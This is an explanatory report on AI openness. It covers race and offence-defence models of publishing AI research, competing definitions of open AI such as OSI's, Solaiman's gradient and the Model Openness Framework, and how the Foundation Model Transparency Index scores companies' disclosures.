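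If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same knowledge. No lab could get ahead, so none would gain from moving faster. Each lab's research would also bring all of them closer to the danger, so each would have to consider all the risk its research added.

Gan illustrates the difference with a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs use half their computing power for capability research and finish the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. With complete and immediate publication, they slow to the pace they would choose under a joint agreement. They use 0.06% of their computing power for capability research, the period lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

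The two models differ because they describe different kinds of sharing. In the worked example above, the leader publishes once and the follower partly catches up, but either can still outpace the other by cutting corners. In Gan's ideal case, every lab shares every finding, so nobody can get ahead and each has the same chance of the prize however fast it works. Bostrom feared that requiring openness might slow research by making it less rewarding, whereas Gan counts the slowdown as a gain in safety.

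In practice, releases are incomplete. Gan notes that a delay before publication gives the publishing lab a head start, that keeping research private restores the incentive to race, and that findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model omits. A lab that publishes on its own is therefore closer to the situation Bostrom feared. To get Gan's result, governments or the labs themselves would need a rule that covers every serious competitor and a way to detect withheld research.

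### Attackers, defenders and time

Race models leave out people who would use published research to do harm. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) address this danger in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They apply to knowledge the idea of an offence-defence balance from international relations, which compares how easy it is to attack with how easy it is to defend. Publication can help both attackers and defenders, so its effect on misuse depends on which it helps more.

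Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it, a skill range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The zone covers different people depending on what a lab releases. A scientific insight helps strong groups that had nearly reached it themselves, code helps less skilled groups, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

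Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers who are considering publishing a risky paper to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Researchers sometimes defend such a paper by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every group could use it.

The benefit to defenders also depends on whether a solution exists, how many people will work on it, and how quickly and cheaply it can reach everyone who needs it. All of these factors favor defenders when the problem is a software flaw. Programmers can often write a correction, or patch, within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it over the internet. This is why security researchers commonly warn the software's maker before publishing.

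Other hazards are much harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Some viruses are hard to make vaccines for. Nuclear engineering is an even clearer example, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a bomb shelter.

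Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles these harder cases, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit nobody can patch. Automated detection may help, but attackers can adapt to it. Grover's developers found that fake news articles written by the program were harder to detect after they had got past its detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the wider benefits of science, so a paper that harms security on balance might still be worth publishing.

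Whether sharing a model raises or lowers risk can depend on how the model is used. Defenders can use a model that finds software flaws to write patches, but they have no comparable fix if the same model also imitates voices.

How much defenders gain also depends on time. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. Well-resourced attackers may steal the weights or use a foreign model. Commey's baseline assumes that these attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and that defenders take 1.43. After a year, such an attacker has a 61% chance of having found one, compared with 50% for a defender, so withholding is still delaying a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers. But casual attackers rarely find substitutes, so a public release would help almost all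 of them. Release can therefore favour defenders over the most capable attackers and still increase the total harm.

A lab could instead give defenders early access and release the model publicly later. This gives them a head start only if they deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose the private period lasts six months and attackers find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate. On the model's assumptions, a defender who needs three months on average to deploy protection has a 74% chance of doing so in time. If deployment takes a year on average, the chance falls to 32%. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) also finds that a temporary lead for defenders helps, whereas immediate public release leads to a race in which both sides advance. Its estimates of what AI can do come from a panel of language models that rated benchmark evidence, so they deserve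 less confidence than measurements.

### The argument from concentrated power

A lab with a lead over its rivals can use the time to be careful, but it may instead pursue profit or influence, or misjudge how safe its system is. If it keeps its work secret, outsiders cannot find the mistake. If the system works, its owners may hold more power than anyone can check. The race model cannot capture this danger because it counts only the teams' payoffs, not the effects on everyone else. There is also reason to doubt that labs close for safety. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that some observers noticed that the shift to secrecy coincided with models becoming economically useful.

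Bostrom accepts that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. He quotes Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom doubts that this would work. If everyone has the algorithms, the owners of the most computing power have the advantage, which favours existing governments and wealthy companies. But if only one last insight is missing, openness could let a very small group add it to everyone else's work and win.

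He also worries about what happens if many people succeed. When attacking is easier than defending, the chance that somebody will attack rises with the number of people who can. Having many AI systems might not keep each of them in check, since systems built from the same shared code may have the same flaw. He concludes that the political effects of a closer race probably raise the risk of extinction on balance.

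This conclusion depends on how the risks of having many powerful actors compare with the risks of having only a few, and Bostrom does not compare them. He explains in some detail how a world with many could fail, but does not estimate how likely a small group is to abuse its position. He says the importance of avoiding a monopoly by such a group depends on whose preferences would prevail. Somebody who trusts the leading labs less than he did could accept every step of his reasoning and still prefer openness.

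Bostrom is much closer to his opponents on outside correction. He suggests that developers can deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get more objective feedback on what a system can do. Outsiders may also be less prone to groupthink and care more about the public good. He therefore favours partial openness, in which outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a lab's plans and goals without receiving everything needed to copy its system. In the terms used earlier, this combines closed artefacts with open inspection. METR's redacted study of Anthropic shows one difficulty with this approach, because inspectors may need the same evidence that the lab wants to keep from competitors. Partial openness does little about concentrated power unless the supervisors can also stop a lab's plans.

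### Directions, conditions and magnitudes

These models can establish the direction of an effect under stated conditions. If safety precautions slow development and enmity stays the same, narrowing a small lead makes the leader less careful. If defenders cannot act on a finding, publishing it can help only attackers. Anyone who disputes such a result has to reject one of the assumptions, which makes it easier to see what people disagree about.

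The models cannot show how large the effects are in reality. A capability gap of 0.2, for example, does not correspond to a particular number of months or test points. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no contest strength produces that result. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, and found that each is best for some combination of inputs. How often each is best depends strongly on the range of input values considered.

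Researchers can measure some of these inputs, such as how long competitors take to match a model and how quickly defenders install a patch. Experiments with open weights can also test what a release adds for attackers. Enmity and the extent to which safety work slows development are harder to measure, partly because labs have an interest in the answers. A lab has a reason to exaggerate the slowdown if it opposes regulation, and to understate it if it wants to reassure customers.

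## Definitions of open AI and how they classify the same release

Whether sharing helps or harms depends on what a lab shares, but people use "open" both for releases of little more than a model's weights and for releases that also include the code and training data. Several groups have tried to define the word precisely enough that two people would classify the same release the same way.

In February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University held the Columbia Convening, where more than 40 researchers and practitioners discussed what "open" should mean in AI. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) reports the results and sorts existing definitions by form. A binary definition classifies a release as either open or not, a gradient places it somewhere between closed and open, and a score gives it a number, for example for how much the developer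 discloses. A definition can also use tiers, each of which requires a release to include a fixed list of parts.

### A yes-or-no test

The best-known binary test comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software. In October 2024, after a public drafting process that began in 2022, it published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition. Under this definition, an AI system is open source if its terms give everyone four freedoms:

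- to use it for any purpose without asking permission
- to study how it works and inspect its components
- to modify it for any purpose, including to change its output
- to share it, modified or not, for any purpose.

People can exercise these freedoms only if they have the system in a form they can work on. For ordinary software, that form is the source code that programmers write, since the machine code that computers run is very hard to alter. A trained model has no exact equivalent, so the Open Source Initiative requires developers to release three things. The first is the parameters, meaning the weights and similar settings. The second is the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data. The third is "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

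The same requirements apply whether a developer offers a whole system, a model or only a set of weights. A company that withholds its training code therefore does not meet the definition, even if it calls its product "open source weights".

Under OSI's definition, a licence may require people who modify a model to share their version on the same terms, but it may not restrict what anyone uses the model for. A licence that forbids harmful uses therefore does not qualify. OSI considers safety and regulation a separate discussion, so a model can meet the definition even if releasing it was unwise.

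While the Open Source Initiative (OSI) was drafting its definition, volunteers tested it on existing models. According to OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, five passed: Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder, Google's T5 and the first OLMo from Ai2. Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both. OSI does not regard these results as certifications. It reviews only legal documents, not individual AI systems, so it does not verify developers' claims that their systems comply.

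### The dispute over training data

The most contested part of OSI's definition is that it requires information about the training data instead of the data itself. In its FAQ, OSI says developers must share data that anyone may copy and pass on, say where to find data that the public can view or buy, and describe in detail any data they cannot legally share, such as patients' records. The definition's own text is looser, because it requires descriptions and lists of sources but not the data, even when developers could freely share it.

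OSI defends this choice partly by comparing models with software. Programmers change a program by editing its source code, but people adapting a trained model usually start from the weights. OSI's volunteers judged that the code for training and data processing matters more for modifying a system than the training data does.

OSI also gives a legal reason for not requiring the release of training data. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on its patients' records but not to publish them. If the definition required the data, OSI argues, open source AI would be limited to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. With a good description of the hospital's data, another hospital could assemble records with the same structure from its own patients and train its own version.

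A counter-draft from critics, *OSAID v1RC2 STRAW*, would have required the training dataset as well as the information about it. ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024) quotes Mozilla's Ayah Bdeir, who defended the published requirement because it already goes further than what many supposedly open source models provide.

The Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) argument is convincing about modifying a model but much weaker about studying one. No description of sources and filters would have revealed the paraphrased test questions in Olmo 3's training data. In September 2026, OSI itself praised a study in which researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised and forgot it. The study relied on the full dataset and the model's checkpoints, neither of which a developer has to release to meet OSI's definition.

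### A gradient

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) uses six levels of access instead of a choice between open and closed. It bases these levels on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example, by its original release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions, with time between them to study harms | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
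| Hosted | A page or app to type into | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | A connection for their own programs, sometimes with the option of further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, with basic documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

More open releases are easier for outsiders to audit and research, but their risks are harder for the developer to control. A developer that runs an API can monitor its users, limit how many requests they send and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this, and users can weaken or remove the safety filters. Developers can also limit access to selected people at several of these levels, although Solaiman warns that this is unreliable for downloads because researchers share files with one another.

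Releases differ in more ways than a single scale can capture. Staged release describes timing, while the other levels describe the kind of access, so GPT-2 started at one level and ended at another. A release of all the training data without the weights would have no obvious place on the scale. The top level has no licence requirement, so a model with restrictions on its use can count as fully open.

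### Tiers

White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, separate two questions that the other definitions combine. Completeness is how many of the parts used to develop a model the developer has released. Openness is whether the licences on those parts let people use, change and share them freely. The framework lists 17 components and arranges them in three classes, each of which includes everything in the one below:

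- **Class III, Open Model:** the architecture, final weights, a technical report, test results, a model card and a data card, which summarises the training data. Sample outputs are optional.
- **Class II, Open Tooling:** also the code for training, running and testing the model, the test data, and supporting software.
- **Class I, Open Science:** also a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them, and checkpoints from key stages of training. Further metadata is optional.

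People can adapt a Class III model and build products on it, but they cannot confirm everything its developer claims. A Class II release includes code that lets them rerun the developer's tests and find faults. Only a Class I release gives them what they need to follow the whole development process.

Under the framework, a required component with a restrictive licence doesn't count, so the release doesn't qualify for the class. This is why Basdevant and colleagues list the framework among the binary definitions even though it has tiers. The one large exception is that the training datasets in Class I may have any licence or none, as long as the developer provides them.

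Developers classify their own models by listing the components and licences in a file, and anyone can dispute the result. The system is therefore cheap to run but depends on honest reporting. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, still recommends it as the reference standard for judging whether AI systems are open enough to count as digital public goods, which are open technologies meant to serve development. The report treats openness as a matter of degree.

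### The same releases under each definition

Three releases show how far the definitions agree. Olmo 3 is a recent model from Ai2. DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention to Chinese open-weight models in January 2025, and DeepSeek has since released newer models. Anthropic's Claude represents closed frontier models. The table adds BLOOM, a multilingual model built openly by more than a thousand researchers in the BigScience collaboration, because its licence causes a disagreement among the definitions that the other three releases do not.

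| Release | Open Source AI Definition | Solaiman's gradient | Model Openness Framework | Reason for the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Passes | Fully open | Class I, if all its licences qualify | Ai2 released the data, code and checkpoints with the weights |
| DeepSeek R1 | Fails | Downloadable | Class III at best, and no class without a data card | The weights have a permissive licence, but DeepSeek kept the training data and training code |
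| Claude | Fails | API access | No class | Anthropic keeps the weights |
| BLOOM | Fails | Fully open | No class | BigScience released the components, but the licence restricts some uses |

These verdicts apply the published criteria but are not official. All three definitions put Olmo 3 at the top. They disagree most about BLOOM, which only the gradient counts as open. Their main dividing lines also differ, so the gradient distinguishes R1 from Claude while OSI's test gives both the same verdict. Anyone can download R1, examine its internal workings and publish the results, but nobody outside Anthropic's control can do that with Claude.

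The meaning of "closed" also varies between definitions. OSI calls Claude fully closed because users lack its components. On Solaiman's scale, Claude is two levels from "fully closed", which she reserves for systems that nobody outside the developer can use.

BLOOM's classification depends only on its licence. White and colleagues call it "source-available", meaning that people can obtain it but not on open terms. OSI's volunteers thought it would probably pass if its terms changed. The licence forbids some uses, which may hardly matter to a researcher who wants to study how BLOOM learned, but matters more than all the released components to a company whose product falls under one of them.

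The definitions disagree in another way about a hypothetical model that a hospital trains on patient records. Suppose the hospital releases the weights and all the code, tests the model on public data, and describes the records in detail without publishing them. The model can pass OSI's test, but it is only "downloadable" on Solaiman's scale and cannot rise above Class II in the framework.

Which definition to use therefore depends on the question. OSI's test and Class I are the relevant standards for whether outsiders can repeat a developer's work, and Class I is stricter about data. For misuse, the important distinction is between API access and downloadable weights, because developers cannot recall weights or monitor their use. Olmo 3 and R1 both have downloadable weights. A safety rule that treated them differently because only one is "open source" would distinguish them by how much researchers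 can learn from them, although the danger comes from what people can do with the weights.

### Open-washing

Open-washing means calling a product open while withholding what people normally expect from an open product. White and colleagues apply the term to developers that release a model's weights and call the model "open source" but withhold the data or attach restrictive terms. Some licences forbid people to train other models on the output, and others require users to negotiate a new licence once they reach a certain size. Meta's recent Muse Spark Open has "open" in its name and a revenue threshold in its licence, although Meta also accurately describes it as an open-weight model.

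Some mislabelling probably comes from confusion. White and colleagues point out that open source licences were written for software, and that many developers don't realise how poorly they suit model weights, which are closer to data than to software. They also cite an analysis of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, which found that about 65% of the models and 72% of the datasets had no licence at all. Other developers take a model with a restrictive licence, train it further, and release the result under an open source licence that they have no right to apply.

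Companies have reasons to use the word "open" loosely. It attracts programmers and goodwill, and European law exempts some open-source models from certain duties. But whether an accusation of open-washing holds up depends on how "open" is defined. BLOOM is not open under the framework's licence rule, yet its makers disclosed far more than many companies that release weights under a permissive licence. Readers can avoid most of this dispute by asking which components are available and on what terms.

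### Properties, actions and effects

Paris and colleagues wanted to know what definitions of open AI leave out when they borrow from software. They used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share, to find distinct uses of "open" in a collection of academic articles. They then analysed the resulting 98 concepts by hand and arranged them in a taxonomy.

They identified three themes: interactivity, freedom and inclusiveness. Roughly, these concern exchange with the outside, the absence of restrictions, and who can take part. OSI's definition is almost entirely about freedom, so it would classify a model that one company designed in secret the same way as one that a thousand volunteers designed together, if both came with the same components and terms.

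The concepts also differ in whether they describe a thing's properties, such as its licence or the availability of its parts; the actions it permits, such as modifying it; or the effects people hope it will have, such as transparency or autonomy. OSI defines open source AI by actions, its four freedoms, and then lists the components that should make them possible. The Model Openness Framework checks properties. Neither checks effects, although people who argue for openness usually care about those most.

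*When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) examines how a release can have the right properties without the actions or effects that should follow. In its simplest example, a licence may allow everyone to modify a model, but most people cannot do so if further training needs very expensive computing hardware. The developer does not control chip prices or export rules, so the same release may be modifiable in one country and not in another.

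R1's size makes it hard to adapt. It has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. That is about twenty times the memory of a top gaming graphics card, and training the model further takes much more memory than running it. DeepSeek also released far smaller models trained on R1's answers, some of which run on ordinary computers, but adapting one of those is not the same as adapting R1.

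Obstacles other than money can also keep people from adapting an open model. Paris and Rismani imagine an organisation that releases a language model for a minority dialect under permissive terms, with its weights, code, data and documentation, hoping that local teachers and programmers will adapt it and depend less on outsiders. Those teachers and programmers may not know that "open source" means they can change the model, and regulations may restrict their digital infrastructure. If somebody else owns the training data, later versions of the data may not be available. Institutions that do adapt the model may still need constant help from its developer to keep it running.

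This case is invented, so it shows how openness might fail, not how often it does. Paris and Rismani borrow from system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in how people, machines and rules interact, as well as in faulty parts. They want developers to ask, before releasing a model, who will use it and what those people would need, which developers cannot learn from a checklist of components.

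Stinckwich and colleagues describe a similar gap in public policy, where an openly licensed system may remain out of reach for most people because the data, computing power and expertise are concentrated elsewhere. When their report appeared, no AI system had been formally recognised as a digital public good. Lack of access alone does not explain this, because the certification standard was still being adapted to AI.

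### Who keeps control

Widder, Whittaker and West make a more radical criticism in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They consider what it takes to build and sell a model, as well as the model itself. They accept that the most open systems allow some oversight and let people experiment with existing models. But they argue that even a perfectly open release would not by itself reduce the concentration of power in the industry, and that companies often use talk of openness in ways that increase it.

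A small company that downloads a model, for example, does not have to pay for the original training, but it still needs chips or rented computing power. It probably cannot collect enough data to train a rival model from scratch. Its customers may already buy software from a large technology company that can add a similar feature. If the small company finds a successful use for the model, the firms that supply computing power and already sell to its customers can profit too.

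Defenders of open weights reply that independence from a particular supplier is still valuable. As OSI points out, people with the weights can run a model on their own machines or choose among hosting companies, and can train it further on data they keep private. Basdevant and colleagues add that research on a model's internal workings requires the weights, and they list avoiding dependence on one vendor among the main benefits of openness. A customer of a closed service may lose access when the provider raises its prices or withdraws the model, whereas nobody can withdraw a copy already on the customer's computer.

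Both sides can be right because they mean different kinds of independence. A hospital that runs R1 on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to DeepSeek or accept its price changes. It still depends on chipmakers for hardware and on DeepSeek, or another well-funded lab, for a better model. Downloadable weights therefore help a good deal with outside study and privacy, but much less with competition at the frontier. Basdevant and colleagues concede that adapting large models can take substantial investment in chips, which leaves well-resourced labs with much of their influence.

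### Open releases from closed institutions

All of these definitions classify releases, but readers can easily mistake the result for a judgment on the developer. A model card may describe known risks, but none of the framework's 17 components covers who decided to publish the model, why, or which other models the developer withheld. Google's T5 passed the check by OSI's volunteers, yet Solaiman found that Google and DeepMind, which have the same parent company, were the most common developers of closed systems in the period she studied. Both findings can be accurate because a single release does not show a developer's overall pattern of decisions.

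Paris and colleagues argue that AI organisations and AI governance need their own concepts of openness. Those concepts would have to cover access given to some people but not to the public. For example, when Anthropic let METR's team examine its internal systems, outsiders learned things about the company that downloadable files could not have shown them, but Claude's classification stayed the same under all three definitions.

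## Scores of how much companies disclose

The definitions of open AI classify releases, so several groups have tried to compare whole companies by scoring how much each one discloses. The best-known score is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published three times since October 2023. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people adapt to many uses, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The index measures transparency, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) distinguishes from the release of weights. A company can therefore score well without letting anyone download its model.

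### How the researchers score a company

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about a company and its flagship model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, published in December 2025. This seems to be the latest edition, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still presented its results as current in mid-October 2026.

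The indicators fall into three domains, and a company earns one point for each indicator it meets. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, including data, labour, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its design, its test results and how the company released it. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens afterwards, including who uses the model, how the company enforces its rules and whether it protects whistleblowers.

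One indicator measures whether a company discloses its policy for keeping and deleting users' data. To earn the point, the company must go beyond an ordinary privacy policy and explain whether and how it removes people's data from its training data when they ask. OpenAI earned the point, but Anthropic did not, because it left unclear how a deletion request affects models it is already training or will train later.

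For the 2025 edition, the researchers invited 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven agreed. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers then wrote reports for six companies they considered too important to leave out. They excluded nonprofits and universities, so Ai2 has no score.

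To write those six reports, the researchers searched company websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. They also built an AI agent on Claude to search the same kinds of source. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so the researchers checked everything it found.

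Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Awarding points at random at the same overall rate would have produced agreement only a little more than half the time. The researchers settled the 138 disagreements by discussion and sent every company its draft scores so it could dispute them. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost ten points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models, gained 19 points.

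### The December 2025 results

The 13 companies averaged about 41 points out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

| Company | Score | Flagship model | Weights public? | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Granite 3.3 | Yes | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Palmyra X5 | No | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Claude 4 | No | Researchers |
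| Google | 41 | Gemini 2.5 | No | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Nova Premier | No | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | o3 | No | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | R1 | Yes | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | Llama 4 | Yes | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Qwen 3 | Yes | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | Medium 3 | No | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | V7 | No | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | Grok 3 | No | Researchers |

Companies disclosed least about how they built their models. The average company earned 27% of the points in this "upstream" category, compared with 46% of the points for the model itself and 49% of the downstream points. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while Mistral and the image-generation company Midjourney earned none. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned three or fewer.

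Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue its developer. No company disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data.

IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly every question. IBM even disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including only $2 million for the final pre-training run. But the model has only about 8 billion weights, roughly 1% as many as R1. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power, so a frontier lab might lose much more than IBM by answering the same questions.

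### Open models from secretive companies

The five developers of open-weight flagship models average 50, compared with 35 for the eight closed developers. Among the five, IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30. The average for open developers depends heavily on IBM, and their median score is 32, below the median of 37 for closed developers.

All five open developers earned at least three of the four points for basic information about their models, partly because anyone can work out a model's size and structure from its published weights. Of the eight closed developers, only Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, earned at least three, and six earned none.

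Weights reveal much less about how a company behaves after release. DeepSeek earned none of the 19 points for disclosing how people use its model, what effects the model has, and how the company monitors problems. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, earned nine. DeepSeek is still more open for people who want to study a model, but Anthropic discloses more about how it responds when its model causes problems.

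The type of customer a company sells to may explain its transparency better than its release policy does. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses average 68, more than twice the average for the rest. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses have more reason than ordinary users to ask about training data and safety tests, because a business that builds a model into its product takes on some of the model's risks. However, one of the four, Amazon, scored only 39, and 13 companies are too few to separate the effects of customer type, company size and open weights.

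### How much of the fall is real

The researchers changed most of the questions between 2024 and 2025, so the 17-point fall in scores doesn't necessarily mean that companies became much more secretive. They kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36, making some stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for a description as vague as "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it specifically optimised in the later stages of training.

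The set of companies also changed. In the published scores, the average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points, to 49. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22. About two-thirds of the headline fall therefore comes from the change in the set of companies.

Even among the same companies, scores moved in opposite directions, which the average does not show. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37. Mistral's flagship in the 2024 edition had public weights, but its 2025 flagship did not, so its two scores are for quite different products.

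The clearest evidence of growing secrecy is that some companies have stopped publishing facts they used to publish. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, and AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Neither company gave the equivalent information in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. These examples show that some companies became less transparent, but not how much transparency fell across the industry.

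The researchers also gathered information differently in each edition. In 2023, they relied on what companies had already made public. In 2024, companies submitted reports, in which they disclosed new information on almost 17 indicators each on average. These disclosures account for much of that year's rise in scores. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's official summary, says that 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024 but only 30% in 2025.

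In the 2025 edition, the seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54, while the other six average 25. This could be partly because a company can disclose things that no search would find, such as an organisation chart, and partly because companies that decline to take part are more secretive in general. To separate these explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that anyone can check from public material, such as whether the company publishes its weights and a log of changes. Companies that wrote reports earned 4.6 of those six points on average, and the others earned 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, so both explanations probably contribute.

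The scores of open developers are harder to compare because IBM and AI21 Labs wrote their own reports, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. IBM also followed the format of the researchers' sample answers almost throughout, which may have helped it meet the exact requirements. But who wrote the report cannot explain all the differences in scores, since Meta also wrote its own and scored only 31.

### What a point records

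Each indicator is worth one point, so a clear policy on deleting users' data counts as much as a description of the training data that would let outsiders recreate it. Topics with more indicators count for more in the total score. Twenty indicators concern training data, and only one covers whether the model's weights are public.

Wan and colleagues also publish percentages for 15 major topics. Counting each topic equally, however many indicators it has, changes the overall ranking only a little. Google and Amazon swap places, as do DeepSeek and Meta, and xAI moves slightly ahead of Midjourney. The other companies stay in the same order.

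A ranking on a single topic may differ greatly from the overall one. DeepSeek comes third for disclosure about computing power, where Anthropic scores zero. Anthropic ties for first for disclosure about the safeguards built into its model, where DeepSeek earns one point in five. *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains* (Kalra, 2025) explains why no single set of weights suits everyone. Researchers need code and data to repeat a result, while musicians may care more about whose work a developer used and whether it credited them.

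Companies can also earn points by explaining why they lack information. For example, a developer that depends on a supplier for its energy figures can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier. The company Writer earned all five points for usage data, although Wan and colleagues found that no company gives detailed figures for how much people use its flagship model. Writer had explained that it lacks information from the businesses that deploy its models, and this seems to have earned it some of those points. The rule is fair to companies that cannot answer, but a company with a high score may have disclosed little.

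A point also does not mean that a statement is true. IBM earned one for reporting a score of 0.87 for deception on a safety test where higher is better. It could have earned the same point with a worse result, or with a wrong one that nobody noticed. To earn points on some other indicators, companies must provide the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat a test, which partly addresses this problem. Only IBM provided them for its risk tests.

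A company that withholds information to prevent harm gets the same zero as one that hides something embarrassing. Google says that describing its training data could help people poison it by planting material that makes the model misbehave. Wan and colleagues reply to a similar worry about the indicator for how a company protects its weights from theft. Eight companies, including Google and Anthropic, gave enough detail to earn that point, and the researchers think this weakens security little, if at all. Their reply is persuasive for a general description of security measures, but it does not show that all 100 answers would be equally harmless.

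### The missing parameter counts

Companies used to announce how many weights, or parameters, their models had. In 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, but in 2023 it declined to give a figure for GPT-4. In the 2025 index, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, including size.

Parameter counts help outsiders to estimate what a model costs to train and run. A standard approximation for language models is

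*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Anyone who knows two of these can estimate the third. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed about 6 × 10²³ operations and 1.2 trillion tokens, which together imply a model with roughly 83 billion parameters.

Google objects to publishing such figures for this reason. It told the researchers that competitors could combine its computing and parameter figures with other disclosures to work out its approach, and that reverse engineering might also expose security weaknesses. The formula supports the first part of this argument, since competitors can use it to calculate a secret figure from a few published ones. But it gives only quantities, and a competitor who knows how much data a developer used still does not know which data to choose or how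 to prepare it.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, also says that transparency declined in 2025, but it draws on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so it isn't independent confirmation. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), the survey also found that API access was the most common form of release among the models it tracked in 2025, and that developers rarely shared their training code.

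### Other scores, other companies on top

Two other indexes score models instead of companies. The European Open Source AI Index, led by the language researchers Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, judges the parts of a release separately. According to Kalra, its standard is that outsiders should be able to understand, audit and reproduce a model, which requires access to its data, code, weights and methodology. Kalra calls open-washing "false openness".

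Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched its Openness Index in December 2025. Models earn points for the availability and licensing of their weights, the data for the main and later stages of training, and their methodology. Ai2's OLMo family came first with 89 points, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67, and no model received full marks. Artificial Analysis says it does not presume any particular score is best, since competition, safety and the law can all justify withholding something.

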